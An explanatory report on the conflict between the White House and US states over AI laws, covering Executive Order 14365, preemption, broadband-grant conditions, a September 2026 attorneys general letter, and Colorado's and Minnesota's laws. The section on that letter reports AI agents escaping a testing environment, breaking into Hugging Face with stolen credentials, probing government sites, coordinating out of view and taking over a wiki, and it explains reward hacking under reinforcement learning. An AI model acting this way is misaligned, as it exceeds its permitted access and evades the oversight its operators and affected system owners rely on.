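# State officials' responses to White House threats to sue over state AI laws

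## What did the White House threaten to do to states with AI laws?

Since late 2025, the White House has threatened to sue US states over their artificial intelligence (AI) laws and to withhold federal grants from them. President Donald Trump formalized both threats in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. Congress has never passed a general AI law, but many states have written their own rules, covering subjects such as discrimination by automated hiring and lending systems, companion chatbots, and the safety of the most capable models. The administration wants to replace these rules with a single, lighter national standard. Some state officials have promised to fight the order in court. Colorado, the only state the order names, has since rewritten its law.

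### Preemption, and the limits of an executive order

The legal idea behind the dispute is preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by saying in a statute that states may not regulate a given subject. Courts also find implied preemption when nobody could obey both the state and federal rules, when the state rule would frustrate the federal rule's purpose, or when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state rules. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make them.

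An executive order is a president's binding instruction to executive branch officials, who must act within the powers they already hold. It does not change state statutes. The law firm Cooley told its clients in *Showdown* (2025) that the December 2025 order preempts no existing state AI law, and that companies must keep complying with each law until a court pauses it or the state repeals it. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), published the day after the signing, criticized some early headlines that wrongly said Trump was "blocking" state AI laws.

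People who disagree about the policy mostly agree that the president cannot broadly override state AI laws on his own. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes the order, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom favors a federal approach, but in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), he called Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption."

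According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has suggested that the federal government may override state AI laws under its authority over interstate commerce. The Constitution gives that authority to Congress, which has not used it to displace state AI laws. Without a statute, the administration must rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine that limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. The administration can only ask judges to apply the doctrine, and they do so one law at a time.

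### From a failed moratorium to an executive order

The White House turned to an executive order after Congress refused to act. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend internet service. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text put every state's whole grant at risk through $500 million in new money, equal to 1.2 percent of the program. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, interpreted the conditions more narrowly.

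Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about the moratorium's effect on state child safety and privacy laws, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. The vote was a defeat for both the White House and the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, among the moratorium's backers, and described the measure as the top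 priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

The Senate was less settled on the wider question of preemption than the 99-1 margin suggests. Senators were voting on one provision, which would have stopped state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Cantwell welcomed the vote as a chance to work on a national framework, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. But the vote did show that preemption on the White House's terms had almost no support in the Senate that summer.

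On 18 November 2025, Trump posted that "overregulation by the States" threatened the growth that AI investment was bringing, and the next day his administration circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy," as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Axios, which had a copy of the draft, judged in *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) that it would have "far less teeth than legislation." The White House planned a Justice Department unit that would take states to court, which Jacobs (2025) covered in *White House threatens states with lawsuits over AI regulation* before Trump had signed anything.

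The White House then appeared to pause the draft, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), while its allies in Congress tried again, this time through the annual defense bill. The attempt failed, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

The signed text is somewhat milder than the leaked draft. The draft attacked two state laws: California's disclosure law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unlawfully disadvantages a protected group. The final version does not mention California. The draft would also have cut broadband money from any state with laws on a federal list, while the final version limits that penalty to states whose listed laws are "onerous". The White House added a short set of exemptions but kept the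 lawsuits, the list and the funding conditions.

### What the order tells federal officials to do

Section 2 of the official text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it federal policy to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI." That policy is the standard for evaluating state laws in the later sections.

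Section 3 threatens lawsuits. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI ..." that are inconsistent with the policy in section 2. The grounds for a challenge include that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment." The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reads the last phrase as allowing any other legal theory the Justice Department can devise. Inconsistency with section 2 only makes a state law a target. Courts cannot strike down a state law for being more burdensome than the president would like, so the task force has to prove in each case that the law violates the Constitution or a valid federal rule.

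The Attorney General created the unit on 9 January 2026 with a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and its members come from the department's senior offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. They consult White House advisers about which laws "warrant challenge." The memorandum does not name any states or laws. In April 2026 the unit entered its first case by joining a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already brought against Colorado. Jung expects the department to find it harder to bring cases without a private plaintiff, and points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time. In November 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described a second Justice Department group that instead coordinates criminal and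 civil enforcement involving AI.

Section 4 of the order requires the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous laws that conflict with the policy." The order does not define "onerous." At a minimum, the list must include laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers (the businesses and agencies that use AI systems) to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also praise state laws that promote innovation. Being listed would not suspend a law, but the list is meant to direct cases to the task force, determine which states lose broadband money, and start the timetable for a proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

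Section 5 of the order threatens part of states' BEAD broadband grants. It directs the Commerce Department to issue a notice that makes states with laws listed as onerous "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." The qualifier matters because Congress wrote the rules for BEAD, and the president cannot rewrite them by order. Non-deployment funds are what a state has left after paying to connect homes and businesses that lack adequate service. They can go to such things as digital literacy courses, telehealth and help with subscription costs. In 2025 the administration required states to weigh cost above every other criterion when choosing projects, and cheaper projects left more money over. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) puts the leftover sum at up to $21 billion, half of the program's money. Cooley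 estimated that Colorado had $405.9 million at risk.

Section 5 also covers grants other than broadband funding. Every federal agency must review its discretionary grants, which it has some freedom to award or refuse, and decide whether it may reserve them for states that have no conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law could still qualify by signing "a binding agreement" not to enforce it for as long as the grant runs. The law would stay on the books, but the federal government would temporarily get much of what it could otherwise get only from Congress or a judge. Section 5 does not itself impose these conditions on any grant.

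Two further provisions are meant to produce federal rules that could preempt state laws. Section 6 directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Section 7 directs the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The reasoning behind section 7 is roughly that a company cannot obey both the federal ban on deceiving customers and a state law that compels it to make its model give false answers, so the state law must yield. This argument depends on some state law actually requiring false answers.

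In July 2026 the FTC released a proposed statement along these lines for public comment. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under the statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

Progress on these tasks has been uneven. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that three measures due on 11 March had not appeared, and said the delay raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

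| Task in the order | Who must act | Due | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | In place since 9 January 2026 |
| List of onerous state laws | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 22 June 2026 (WLF) |
| Notice on BEAD money | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Not out by 29 September 2026 (Roll Call) |
| Proceeding on a disclosure standard | FCC chairman | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list on 22 June 2026 (WLF) |
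| Statement on deception and preemption | FTC chairman | 11 March 2026 | Proposal open for comment from July 2026 (Broadband Breakfast) |
| Recommendation for a federal law | White House advisers | No date | Framework out on 20 March 2026 |

### The request to Congress

The action in the last row could change the law most. Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the result was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that earlier White House documents on AI set out strategy, whereas in this one the White House asks Congress for specific legislation.

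The White House document is a few pages of recommendations, without statutory text. In it, the White House mainly asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens." States could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon." They also could not unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. The last restriction would remove a kind of liability that states might otherwise use to make companies guard against misuse.

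The framework proposes some federal rules in exchange, mostly to protect children: age checks on services that minors are likely to use, parental controls, and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely instead on existing agencies and "industry-led standards." If a state lost its power to regulate AI development, a federal regulator would therefore not necessarily take over that work. On the day of publication, EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

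### What the White House exempted

Section 8 of the order also says the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined."

These exemptions limit what the president's advisers may propose to Congress, and nothing in the order applies them to the task force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions. The federal government could therefore still sue over a state child safety law without breaching the order. Cooley nevertheless took the exemptions as a sign that the administration would leave state action in those areas alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect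 consumers and children. That assurance is broader than the exemptions, but it is only a statement of how officials intend to use their discretion, and they could change their minds.

The framework would let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies and users, including laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. States would also keep their zoning powers over where AI infrastructure goes and their rules for their own use of AI. The wording on children looks narrower than the order's. A ban on child sexual abuse material would plainly survive, because it applies to everyone, whatever tools they use. A statute written only for AI companion chatbots is a "child safety protection" in the order's terms, but is hard to call generally applicable. Many of the newer state laws on children and AI are this specific, and whether they would survive depends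 on how Congress drafted the exemption.

### The administration's case

Of the reasons given in the order's opening section, the argument about compliance costs is the easiest to accept. Each state can set its own definitions, deadlines and reporting forms. The cost of working through them hardly varies with a company's size, so it is a much heavier burden for a start-up with ten employees than for Microsoft, which is why the order singles out start-ups. An AI model is also usually one product used in every state. If a developer cannot sensibly build a separate version for each state, it will tend to build for the strictest, and the legislators of one large state end up setting policy for people who never elected them. The leaked draft included this complaint explicitly. It also cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law, so that count is a poor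 measure of actual burdens. Neither the draft nor the signed order contains an estimate of what it costs to comply with the existing laws.

Competition with China makes the argument urgent. The order describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" in a technology still in its "earliest days." Fortune summarizes Trump's view as that an industry spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy needs an uncluttered regulatory field while it competes with China. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, a supportive analysis from a free-market think tank, ties the national standard to a "try-first" policy in an "AI Cold War." On this view, a delay that would be tolerable in most industries could make the country permanently lose its lead. This is a good reason for Congress to want one national rule, but a weaker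 reason to choose the light one the White House has in mind, since a strict national standard would also end the patchwork of state laws.

The objection to compelled changes in model output would apply even if only one state had an AI law. The order's example is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default, and its predictions are accurate but differ on average between two groups. If the law treats the difference itself as suspect, the bank has a motive to adjust the predictions until the gap closes, which makes them less accurate. The administration regards this as a state ordering a company to misstate its model's results.

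The word "may" matters there because Colorado's law had not taken effect when Trump signed the order, and the order cites no model that any state law has forced to give a false answer. Defenders of such laws would add that a prediction can be inaccurate because the data behind it is biased, in which case correcting for the bias makes the output more accurate.

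## What did Washington and the states do in September 2026?

No new White House threat to sue states over AI has come to light from September 2026. The threat states faced that month came from the December 2025 order. Some versions of the story date the threat to September, but their wording matches an article in which Jacobs described the order while the administration was still preparing it. In the same article, state officials and local experts argue that "regional nuances" are essential to managing AI's risks. They were therefore responding to the planned order, not to any White House action in September 2026.

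By September the threat was nine months old, and the administration had carried out only part of it. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force had not yet filed any lawsuits as the March deadlines approached, according to *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, a guide to the order by the law firm Baker Botts. The task force first entered a case in April. In February, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union predicted in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026) that for the most part the plan would not stop states from regulating AI.

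California kept legislating. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 35 technology bills in four batches in September, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Two bills he signed early in the month set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

### The turn to AI safety

The main argument in September was about whether to slow development of the most capable models. AI companies disclosed new cases in which their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had reached US and Australian government websites. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the companies were "gambling with our lives." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry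 to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one over safety concerns.

Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax," according to Lau and colleagues. In a social media post on 19 September, he announced an "AI Force" and said he would soon appoint an AI czar. He blamed Democrats for public concern about data centers and AI risk, and promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. This promise concerned federal action and fits the policy behind the December 2025 order, but it was not a new threat against the states.

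On 3 September, five state legislators who had led the passage of their states' laws on frontier AI developers appealed directly to the companies in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. They asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify compliance.

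Bores and colleagues turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They said a voluntary framework should not replace action by states, Congress or international bodies. Their statement does not mention the December 2025 order or federal lawsuits. The White House considers state AI laws too burdensome, while the sponsors of what they call the three strongest frontier safety laws think those laws are not enough on their own.

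The plan is legally risky because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. Four paying subscribers to AI chatbots made that claim later in September, in a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. A public request from five state legislators would not give the companies a defense against such a claim.

### The attorneys general's letter of 24 September

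New York's Letitia James led a coalition of state attorneys general that sent a letter about their concerns to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers of Congress. The letter is dated 23 September, and the coalition released it the next day.

News reports and press releases differ on the coalition's size. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counts 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, a total of 25, while the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) counts 26 attorneys general. The correct total is 26. The list in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) comes to 24 states, the District and American Samoa once Illinois is added. ABC's article also names 24 states, but its count seems to leave out New York, which it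 mentions separately.

Eight of the 24 states that signed are in the West (Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington). Five are in New England (Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Vermont), and six are farther down the Atlantic coast (New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina). The other five are Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin in the Midwest, and Oklahoma. Colorado is the only state that the December 2025 order names.

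The coalition calls itself bipartisan, but *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) identifies only one Republican among the signatories, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. Concern about the incidents is more evenly spread between the parties. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general had sent OpenAI their own letter, asking it to preserve records and halt certain tests. Only Drummond signed both letters, so 40 people signed at least one. Signing the August letter did not commit anyone to a position on preemption, so the 40 names are not evidence of broad Republican support for state AI laws.

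#### The risks

The attorneys general warned that unchecked AI "endangers Americans" and could soon threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. Their main evidence was a break-in on 16 July at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Within a week OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get in. The attorneys general argued that a person who did the same would probably have committed a crime. They noted that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese developer had since reported similar incidents.

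The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalizes it for failing. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that cheats scores as well as one that does the task honestly, and training can reinforce the cheating. They said the industry had known about such behavior for years.

Much of the letter concerns how OpenAI handled the incident. According to Connecticut Daily Intel, the attorneys general accused the company of knowing what its agents could do, failing to monitor them adequately, and playing down the breach. OpenAI first said that a few agents had gone to extremes to achieve a narrow testing goal. Outside researchers then found that more than 1,200 of its agents had been collaborating on more complex projects as early as May. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki site until after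 news reports about it had appeared.

These details support the letter's main argument, which is about incentives. The attorneys general accept that the companies may be able to prevent such harms themselves, but doubt that they will, because "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed." To support this, they quoted people in the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that confidence in safety must limit how far companies scale up their systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The incidents are stronger evidence than Hubinger's figure, which is one researcher's judgment, because the companies admitted that the incidents happened.

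#### What the attorneys general want from Congress

The coalition asked for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks. It wanted the government to lead investigations of AI incidents and publish the findings, and the people who make critical safety decisions to be free of pressure to maximize profit. It also called for international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, and for safeguards against anticompetitive behavior.

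Its last demand, as the Illinois Attorney General summarizes it, is that Congress rule out preempting state laws and give state officials "full authority" to enforce the federal rules. A ban on preemption would keep the states' own statutes in force, such as the California, New York and Illinois laws that the attorneys general cited. The enforcement power would let a state attorney general sue a company under the new federal law, which would matter most under an administration that did not want to enforce the law itself.

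The coalition asked for more than floor preemption, a common compromise in which a federal minimum overrides weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in force. Taken literally, its demand would protect the weaker rules too. The practical difference might be small, since companies would have to meet the federal minimum anyway.

The demand is hard to reconcile with the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March. Both ask for federal legislation, but the White House wants a light national standard to replace many state laws, while the attorneys general want closer federal oversight of AI development and want states to keep regulating it.

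The attorneys general's evidence supports federal regulation more than it supports separate state laws. An agent that escapes from one company's test and breaks into another company's systems can cause harm anywhere in the country, and the White House could cite the same incidents to support its view that AI development is "inherently interstate." The attorneys general themselves wrote that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters." Their case for keeping state power is more practical. They told Congress that they were already trying to hold the companies accountable under existing state laws, and Congress has not passed a general law that could replace those laws.

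The attorneys general wrote to Congress, mainly about the summer's incidents, so it is hard to read their letter as a reply to the lawsuit threat. William Tong of Connecticut called Trump "worse than useless" that day, but he was criticizing the president for doing too little about AI. Tong said his state was doing what it could through legislation and litigation and needed leadership from Washington. Keith Ellison of Minnesota focused more on state power, and his office put the demands on preemption and enforcement at the top of its announcement.

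Even if Congress met the demand in full, the threat of lawsuits might remain. A clause saying that a new AI statute does not preempt state law would address only preemption under that statute. The Justice Department could still argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce, which is a separate constitutional claim. Congress can authorize states to impose such burdens, but courts expect it to do so clearly, so the attorneys general would probably need wording that explicitly approves state AI regulation.

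Congress did not act quickly on the letter. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. Some states went ahead without Congress. In late September, Florida's attorney general, who had not signed the letter, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

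### The order and industry accord of 29 September

Five days after the letter, the White House announced its own response. Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and reached a safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." State AI statutes contain their own definitions of the systems they cover, and neither this order nor the December 2025 order can amend them.

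The accord has more to do with the substance of state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the companies promised to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. None of these commitments concerns state law itself. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

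The accord partly addresses the attorneys general's worry about incentives, since it would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work. But it is voluntary, and the attorneys general had asked for federally overseen testing and government-led investigations because they did not trust the companies to police themselves.

The accord also overlaps with what California did earlier in the month. Both rely on independent auditors, but California created a legal system for registering them, whereas the accord relies on the companies' commitments. A company could comply with both. A voluntary agreement between the president and six companies is not federal law, so it cannot preempt state rules. The accord is more useful to the White House politically, because the administration can now claim that the industry has accepted outside checks and that state rules are unnecessary.

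Attorney General Todd Blanche made a similar argument on the same day. He opposed new AI laws, saying "We Don't Need It," and pointed to existing regulations (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). His view matters to the states because his department runs the AI Litigation Task Force. However, opposing new laws is different from threatening to sue over existing state laws.

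The administration has since added two more bodies, the White House's Super Intelligence Force in October and a Justice Department task force on AI misuse in November. Dille describes the task force as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether either will have a role in challenging state laws.

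## Which state AI laws are exposed to a federal challenge?

The Justice Department has so far argued in court against two state AI laws, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination and Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of real people. Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, so Minnesota's ban is the only law in force that the department has criticized before a judge. The FTC has also suggested, in its proposed policy statement, that federal law may preempt Colorado's replacement act. Most other laws commonly listed as exposed, including California's and New York's rules for frontier developers, are listed because lawyers and journalists expect a challenge.

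These laws are a small share of what states have passed. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) counts 145 AI-related laws enacted in 2025 alone. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) cites a count of just over 70 for the same year, so the total depends on the definition of an AI law.

The table runs from the strongest evidence of federal opposition to the weakest.

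| Law | Federal action so far | Who is covered | In force | Feature that draws, or may draw, objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit against it; the December 2025 order names it | Developers and deployers of AI used in major decisions about people | Never; Colorado replaced it | Duty to prevent unintended unequal outcomes, with an exemption for promoting diversity |
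| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Justice Department criticized it in a court filing | Owners and operators of services that can nudify images | 1 August 2026 | Applies regardless of consent or knowledge |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | FTC proposal criticizes it | Developers and deployers of automated tools used in major decisions about people | 1 January 2027 | Liability that may lead companies to change a model's outputs |
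| California SB 53 (2025) | Leaked draft order attacked it; the signed order does not mention it | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those with revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Compulsory safety disclosures |
| California AB 2013 (2024) | None known | Developers of generative AI | 1 January 2026 | Compulsory disclosures about training data |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None known | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Compulsory safety disclosures |
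| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | None known | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Compulsory outside audits |

### Laws the Justice Department has opposed in court

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines that discrimination by what the use of a system "results in," so a company could have broken the law without meaning to treat anyone differently.

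Most of the work would have fallen on deployers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), they would have had to adopt a risk management policy, complete a detailed impact assessment and, in some cases, review a system's performance every year. The act also required them to notify people before using a system to make a decision about them, explain the decision afterward, and let them correct their data. Developers were required to give deployers documentation of any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act, under a consumer protection law with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

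On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's act as a party, arguing that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act forced companies to monitor their results by race and sex to prevent unintentional "disparate impact," which occurs when a neutral-looking rule produces unequal results for different groups. For example, a hiring tool that favors unbroken work histories may reject more women than men although nobody designed it to. The department also objected that the act let companies deliberately favor some groups, because it exempted algorithms that discriminate in order to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination."

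These objections are specific to how Colorado wrote its act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make companies publish safety plans, have no disparate impact rule or diversity exemption, so the Colorado case is of little help in judging how exposed they are. The court also never ruled on the objections. It paused enforcement because Colorado was about to replace the act.

Minnesota's ban is much shorter and carries much larger penalties. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image or video, or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such a service. To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that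 the body part belongs to the person depicted.

The ban exempts services that require substantial technological or artistic skill from a user who directs and controls the output, according to *Nudification technology*, a nonpartisan summary for the Minnesota House (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). The exemption would probably cover someone who paints over a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software, but it would not cover a chatbot that does the same thing after a one-line request.

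Minnesota's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service that allowed 1,000 unlawful uses could face up to $500 million. The people in the pictures can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. Minnesota's ban therefore exposes companies to many more potential plaintiffs than Colorado's acts, which only that state's attorney general can enforce.

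The Justice Department criticized Minnesota's nudify ban on 18 August 2026 in a statement of interest, a filing that gives the federal government's view without making it a party. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department said it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to the ban's breadth. The ban lacks three limits found in the federal laws the department cited. Those laws apply only when someone acts knowingly and, if the person shown is an adult, only when that person did not consent. They also exempt matters of public concern.

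The department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The picture could violate Minnesota's ban, even if the man had made it himself, because the state's definition of an intimate part includes the breast and the inner thigh. The example is far from the abuse the legislature was trying to stop, but the ban's wording matters more than its purpose here because private plaintiffs can sue as well as the state.

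Federal and Minnesota law also apply at different points. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after someone reports it. Minnesota requires services to prevent the image from being made, which in practice means changing what the AI tool can do. This comes closer to regulating the design of AI products, which the White House wants to reserve for the federal government. The department cited the administration's executive orders on AI and warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security.

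The filing also shows the limits of the White House's assurance, reported by Fortune in June, that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. About two months later, the department criticized Minnesota's ban on fake nude images, which protects both because it covers adults and minors. A federal judge has since refused to suspend the ban while xAI's lawsuit continues, but did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

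### Colorado's replacement act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires much less of companies, but covers more kinds of technology. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines its subject as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs such as predictions, rankings or scores. That could include a traditional credit scoring formula that few people would call AI.

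The act applies only when such a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, a phrase the attorney general is expected to clarify in rules. It no longer covers legal services and exempts many routine uses, including advertising, cybersecurity and fraud prevention.

Suppose a bank uses a scoring tool to help decide who gets a mortgage. Under the 2024 act, the bank would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment before using the tool, and would have had to take reasonable care that the tool did not discriminate. Under the 2026 act, the bank must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it turns someone down, it must also explain that person's rights to see their data, correct mistakes and have a human reconsider the decision. The developer must tell the bank what the tool is for, what kinds of data were used to train it, and when not to use it.

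Colorado also dropped the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Under the new act, the state's existing anti-discrimination law applies to decisions involving these tools. A court would divide fault between developer and deployer according to their responsibility, and a developer is not liable if a deployer uses its tool in a way the developer did not intend. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, but the attorney general can waive this period for knowing or repeated violations.

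These changes did not satisfy the FTC. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models." Its release did not distinguish between the original and revised acts, but the proposed policy statement does. Arnold & Porter report that the FTC acknowledged Colorado's revisions and still found that the new version "poses many of the same concerns." The FTC objects to the liability provisions, arguing that they pressure developers to alter outputs and that developers who do so without telling customers may be deceiving them in violation of federal law.

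This argument could apply well beyond Colorado. SB 26-189 holds a bank's software to the same anti-discrimination law that already covers its loan officers. If that conflicts with federal law, then any state's ordinary anti-discrimination law could be vulnerable whenever a company uses AI to make a decision. That would be hard to reconcile with the White House's own framework for Congress, which would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI companies.

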